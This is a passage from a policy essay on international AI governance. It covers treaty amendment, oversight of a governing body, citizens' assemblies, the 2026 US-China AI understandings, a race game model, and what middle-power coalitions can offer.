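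A constitution can make its drafters' mistakes hard to correct. The Security Council has the same five permanent members as in 1945, and the Charter still lists two of them as the Republic of China and the Soviet Union. Each can veto amendments to the Charter, including any that would remove its veto. A 1986 amendment to the ILO's constitution would abolish the seats reserved for leading industrial countries, but it still lacked enough ratifications nearly four decades later. To take effect, it needs the consent of some of the countries that hold those seats.

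States can sometimes fix a bad treaty through a separate agreement. Several industrial countries refused to join the law of the sea convention because they disliked its rules on seabed mining. In 1994, states rewrote those rules through such an agreement, four months before the convention took effect. But that was 12 years after the convention opened for signature, and AI governance can't wait that long.

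Even a quick treaty amendment would be too slow to keep a compute threshold up to date. The fastest amendment to the UN Charter took effect 20 months after adoption. If training methods become three times more efficient each year, the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold in that time (3^(20/12) ≈ 6.2). At 60 times a year, the fast end of the range given earlier, it falls about 900-fold. The annotated draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests that numerical thresholds might be set outside the treaty text, as they are for nuclear inspections, and Article 8 follows that suggestion.

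Expiry dates have a drawback because they change who can block a decision. Suppose the body has 60 members and any decision needs two-thirds, or 40 votes. If restrictions last until members repeal them, 21 countries can keep a bad restriction in force by refusing to vote for repeal. If restrictions lapse unless members renew them, 21 countries can end a good one, perhaps because a few of them have companies that want to sell the restricted model. It makes sense to accept this second risk for powers that take something away from people, such as the power to restrict a model, but not for the duty to warn a neighbour about a dangerous flaw, which should continue even when members disagree.

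### Who would restrain the governing body?

A council that can hold back the world's strongest models would be worth capturing. A member government could vote to delay a foreign competitor's product and claim to be acting out of caution. Its spy agency could try to keep a hacking model that everyone else had to give up. The joint project proposed by some researchers would be more exposed to such abuse than the body sketched here, because the same governments would own the model and decide who could use it. Article 2 separates the council, the testers and the appeals panel to guard against this abuse, but a council under pressure from powerful members could still appoint friendly people to the other two.

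Secret rules would make such abuse harder to notice. Stanger reports that under the American order of June 2026, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" through classified benchmarking. Companies can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access. Officials circulated the detailed framework privately among a few companies and will not publish it. Stanger compares this with China, where the internet regulator reviews models before release and negotiates the real terms in private. An international body would have good reasons to keep attack methods secret, but hardly any to hide the threshold, the procedure or how each member voted.

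How an overseer is funded also matters. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Wall Street funds to regulate itself. Developers would submit models for testing before release, and models would eventually have to pass before they could be sold in the United States. Stanger thinks this is much better than the improvised interventions of 2026, but expects an overseer created by the industry to have the same weakness as Facebook's board. Member governments should therefore fund an international body in fixed shares, with the largest share capped so that no country could close it by withholding payment.

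None of this provides public consent. Ministers would negotiate the text, legislatures might approve it in one vote, and little-known officials would apply it. People in countries that stayed out would have no say, even though the council's decisions could determine whether their hospitals got a security tool.

### Landemore's citizens' assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They start from the same kind of trust dilemma as Katzke and Futerman, but apply it to companies as well as countries. Companies and countries need verification and a witness that all sides believe before they can trust one another enough to slow down. Evaluators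 that a company hires to judge it against its own limits cannot reassure its rivals. The assembly is meant to provide the missing credibility.

Taiwan has tried something similar on a smaller scale. In 2024, after deepfake investment scams spread, its digital ministry recruited 447 representative citizens through a text-message lottery to discuss what online platforms should do. Stanger recounts that support for making platforms reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points once participants weighed the trade-offs. Nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content, and within months the government wrote some of their concerns into law. Tang was the ministry's founding minister and is therefore not a neutral advocate of the method, but in this case ordinary people changed their minds about a technical policy and a government acted on the result. Frontier AI would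 be much harder, because Taiwan's process involved only one country and no secret evidence.

A global assembly would be hard to make representative. If organisers drew 500 people by lot from the world's population, about 175 would come from India and China, around 21 from the United States, and most likely none from Norway. Reserving seats for each country would solve that problem, but people would no longer have equal odds of being chosen. Participants from authoritarian countries might also fear punishment for what they said, and rivals would argue about who chose the experts briefing the assembly. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate change as its first subject. It would be worth studying how that assembly handled these problems before anyone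 designs one for AI.

AI could help more people take part in such assemblies, which have usually been limited to tens or hundreds of people, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The commentary describes AI tools that can sort and summarise far more contributions. Landemore, quoted in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, suggests that companies could use their best models to ask users urgent questions about AI, since ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June. But this would let the companies run the consultation about their own regulation, and their users aren't a random sample of the public. An independent body would at least have to write the questions, check the summaries and find people who don't use chatbots.

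Citizens are poorly placed to decide whether Heron should be on hold by Monday. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that they could instead help decide before an emergency what officials may do in one, and judge afterwards whether officials had acted legitimately. In the sketch above, an assembly might conclude that a 30-day hold was justified but that the council was wrong to refuse access to hospitals outside the membership. The council could reject that advice, but it would have to explain why publicly before members next voted on renewing its powers.

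## Can a framework work if the United States or China stays out?

Other governments can test AI models, warn one another and protect their own networks even if the United States and China stay out. But they can't limit the training of the strongest models, or stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights, without help from the government with authority over the developer. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. In the autumn of 2026, those two countries committed in writing to nothing more specific than holding a dialogue about AI and setting up a channel for incidents.

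### What each absence would cost

Most leading American models are closed and most leading Chinese ones have open weights, so a framework without the United States would have different weaknesses from one without China.

| Task | If the United States stays out | If China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Institutes can test American models only if the company agrees or EU law compels it | Institutes can download Chinese open-weight models, but only after release |
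| Sharing | Members may not hear what American officials know about unreleased models | Members may get no official warning of a dangerous release or an incident at a Chinese company |
| Controlling access | Washington can still cut foreign defenders off from the strongest models | Anyone may be able to download a similar model about half a year later |

The framework would weaken sooner if the United States stayed out, because the most capable models appear there first, but China's absence would matter increasingly over the following months as open models caught up.

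### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own list of results. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House wrote that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. China's list, published in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two commitments in almost the same words, but uses "AI" instead of "SI". The White House also reported an agreement to use the term "super intelligence", which China's list does not mention.

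An exchange of views doesn't oblige either government to reveal a test result. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An American official who used it might also be revealing a weakness to a country suspected of stealing American technology. A White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Even so, analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

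On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a fuller agenda, in which he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a real advance, but Bessent was describing only the US government's expectation.

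Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails". Yet Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The Xinhua account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention guardrails, but says Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy.

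The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. One requires humans to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other says no "major military operation" may begin without a human. If an officer launched an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, that would break the first version but might satisfy the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

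| Claim | Who made it, and how | Does the other government's written account match? |
|---|---|---|
| A protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists (May) | Bessent, on television | China's September list doesn't include one |
| An AI dialogue and an incident channel (September) | Both governments, in writing | Yes |
| An exchange of testing methods (10 November) | Bessent, in a speech, as an expectation | Xinhua's Shenzhen account doesn't mention it |
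| AI under human control (19 November) | China, in writing, as Xi's position | The Chinese account doesn't present it as a joint commitment |
| Joint guardrails (19 November) | Trump, in spoken remarks | Xinhua doesn't mention them |
| Humans in military decisions (20 November) | Bessent, on television | Xinhua doesn't mention it |

The two governments have put a commitment of this kind in writing before. In November 2024, both published accounts of a meeting in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A spoken understanding may still influence officials, but a later president can deny it more easily, and generals have no text to follow.

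Competition has continued alongside the talks. The American rule on renting chips through foreign data centres took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them an early chance to clarify in writing what they meant in November.

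### Why both might race

As in the earlier game, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a country does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint. The values here are again invented. They are for country A, and country B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |

If p is the chance that B shows restraint, A can expect 3p from restraint and 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from racing. Racing is worth one point more whatever p is, so both countries race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both showed restraint.

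Now suppose A's leaders come to believe that the winner of a race might lose control of its own AI, which cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. Racing is then worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint, worth 3p, is at least as good if A thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to restrain itself. At 40 percent, A would still race, because racing is worth 1.4 and restraint 1.2. At 60 percent, A would hold back, because restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. Inspections and a working incident channel could therefore change A's choice by making A more confident that B will hold back, even if A's preferences stay the same.

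Fear of a catastrophe doesn't always favour restraint. If the danger also made mutual racing worth 0 and changed nothing else, A would do at least as well by restraining itself, whatever B did. But if B lost control of its AI, A would probably suffer too. If that made restraining itself while B raced worth −1 to A, A would again need to be 50 percent confident in B. A's leaders therefore have to estimate both how large the danger is and how much their own restraint would reduce it.

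It can also help that governments choose more than once. In an example with the original values, the countries choose every quarter and care about each quarter 80 percent as much as the one before. If either side cheats, both race once the other finds out, so the cheat gets 4 a quarter until then and 1 afterwards, instead of a steady 3. Cheating leaves a country better off only if the other side takes at least five quarters to discover it. But if a few months' lead could settle the contest permanently, the other side might have no chance to respond.

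The game leaves out third countries, as well as companies that race while their governments negotiate. It treats restraint as a single choice, although delaying a release by a month is a much smaller sacrifice than halting training. It also assumes that both governments know what each outcome would bring, when they disagree about how close dangerous AI is and who is ahead.

### Where to begin

The best argument for **a US-China agreement first** is that no other pair of governments could restrain so much of the frontier. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. A Fudan University commentary (2026), written after the leaders' summit in May, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Chatham House is much less hopeful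 about a binding deal. It argues that the United States has no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept outside access to model weights and training. These are strong objections to a treaty on training, but an agreement on incidents and testing methods would not require such limits or access. The larger worry for other countries is that the United States and China might settle questions such as access for foreign hospitals without consulting them.

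**A coalition of other states** could start sooner, because its likely members already want common tests and warnings. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and urges Britain to help them. If a crisis then changed minds in Washington or Beijing, the coalition could offer procedures it had already tried. But these countries depend on foreign technology. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch cabinet's plan names Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as partners. Yet the Netherlands also belongs to Pax Silica, through which the United States works with partner countries on chip supply and AI computing. An opposition leader called the Dutch plan a "toothless tiger", and the only money it mentions is €120 million.

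**A US-led group of allies** would have the strongest closed models and most of the companies that chipmaking depends on. Many of its members already share secrets, and Pax Silica gives them an economic reason to stay. Chatham House calls it a "coalition of capabilities", held together more by economic interests than common values, and cites the scholar Anton Leicht's view that such a group might eventually be stronger than one built on values. The June 2026 order cut off allies as well as rivals, so members have good reason to want written promises about access. China would probably see the group as an attempt to contain it, which could make a later agreement harder.

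**A universal UN process**, which China favours, would include the countries most likely to be harmed by models built elsewhere and leave companies fewer places to escape the rules. Chatham House warns that the UN lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI, and that seeking consensus tends to weaken a text until everyone can accept it. American withdrawals from bodies such as the World Health Organization have also weakened the wider UN system. The UN is therefore better suited to creating a simple duty that every country could accept, such as naming an official who can receive an AI warning at any hour, than to setting test thresholds.

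**National rules without a shared framework** don't require a summit, and courts can enforce them. They are also becoming more alike. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that governments worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards framework both use roughly 10²⁶ operations as a reference point for the most advanced systems. New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report incidents within about 72 hours. GCSP would like other places to adopt this requirement, and argues that industries such as aviation and nuclear power adopted reporting deadlines without waiting for treaties. But governments needed the 1986 convention to create a duty to warn other countries about nuclear accidents. Without a similar duty for AI,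 a company could report an incident to New York on time and a hospital in Kenya might never hear about it.

Governments can pursue several of these routes at once. The most practical combination is probably for a coalition to start testing and sharing warnings under its members' own laws while the United States and China work out how to use their incident channel. The coalition should publish its methods and let either country join one activity without accepting the rest.

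### What can other states offer or withhold?

Other states can influence companies most directly through access to their **markets**, which they can restrict without permission from Washington or Beijing. Suppose a developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the coalition's countries. If the coalition made it wait 30 days before selling each yearly model there, the developer would lose at most about 2 percent of its annual revenue (0.25 × 30/365), and probably much less, since customers could keep using the old model. Leaving those markets would cost it 25 percent, so it would probably comply. But if the coalition demanded a six-month delay worldwide, complying could put up to half a year's revenue at risk, and the company might prefer to leave.

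The EU's experience suggests some caution. Chatham House observes that other countries copied some of the EU's earlier technology laws but have mostly not copied its AI rules, and that investment attracts governments more strongly than regulation does. Market rules also do little against a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, though they could still influence a Chinese developer that wants to sell services to European businesses.

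**Chipmaking equipment** looks like a stronger form of pressure, but it would be hard to use. The Netherlands is home to the lithography company ASML, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential materials and parts. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, partly under American pressure, so it has already used much of its influence there. Threatening the United States would be riskier, because Washington could retaliate and ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego. Refusing to sell new machines would also not affect chips already in use. These countries could more realistically ask for something modest in return for sales, such as a record of every advanced AI chip that leaves a factory.

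Governments can do more with **testing skill** by offering it to companies than by threatening to withhold it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, which gives companies a practical reason to cooperate. But AISI's access depends on the companies' goodwill. If Britain withdrew its testers in protest, the company would lose some free security work and Britain would lose its early access to the model. A group of institutes would be in a stronger position if their members' laws required a joint test before a model could be sold. The institutes could also offer both Beijing and Washington their results on Chinese open-weight models.

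**Joint development** is the most ambitious option. Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, to build frontier models together. Their economic argument is sound. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so partners save money by training one together, although the cost of running it still rises with the number of users. The blueprint projects that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Ten countries splitting the 2028 cost equally would each pay about $2 billion.

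The partners could plausibly train one very large model. The blueprint relies on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If those 500,000 chips were about as fast as Nvidia's H100 and could work as a single cluster, they could complete 10²⁶ operations in roughly six days. Keeping up would be harder, since 500,000 chips is about 2.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The blueprint's estimate of available talent is also optimistic. It says 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who already work for American employers.

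The partners would have nothing to withhold until they had a competitive model, and building one would add another competitor to the race and another model that malicious actors could obtain. The joint project makes more sense as insurance against another sudden cut-off and as a way to secure a place in later negotiations.

Britain has to decide how to use these advantages during its G20 presidency. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead efforts to secure global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board. The paper is right about loss of control, because many of the necessary checks would happen inside American and Chinese companies, often before a model's release. Britain needs the two countries much less for a system that warns hospitals about a new hacking ability. It could start that system with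 willing countries and offer Washington and Beijing early warnings about each other's released models, which both would have selfish reasons to want.

### Would a partial framework only slow its members?

An agreement can leave its members exposed if a rival stays outside it. The United States, China and Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In 2025, five members that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving, because they no longer wanted to give up a weapon that Russia could use. A government that had given up AI models capable of advanced hacking might likewise leave an AI agreement if a rival used such a model against it.

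An AI agreement slows its members more if it delays training than if it delays release. Open Chinese models trail the best closed ones by about six or seven months in hacking. Suppose a US-led group held back each new model for 30 days while a second institute tested it. The public would get the model a month later, but during that month the developer could continue its research and vetted defenders could use the model. A six-month halt to training would be much more damaging, because it could erase nearly all of the lead in hacking. Most members of a coalition without the United States have no frontier developer to slow down, so the main drawback for them would be getting some products late.

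The objection is strongest for AI that speeds up AI research. A rule that stopped a company from using a new model in its own research would slow work on the next one, and a rival that ignored the rule could gain ground every month. Members shouldn't accept such a limit alone unless they think the model is dangerous enough to justify losing the lead.

An agreement can deal with this by bringing its duties into force at different times. Testing and warnings could begin with a handful of members. Limits on training could wait until members had, say, 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. By the blueprint's figures, that would require both the United States and China to join. The ozone protocol of 1987 had a similar condition. It required at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, to join before it took effect, and they did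 so in under 16 months.

The limits may never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, including the United States and China, which have only signed it. Its supporters built the monitoring network anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. An AI coalition could likewise run its tests and issue warnings for years before either country accepted a limit on training.
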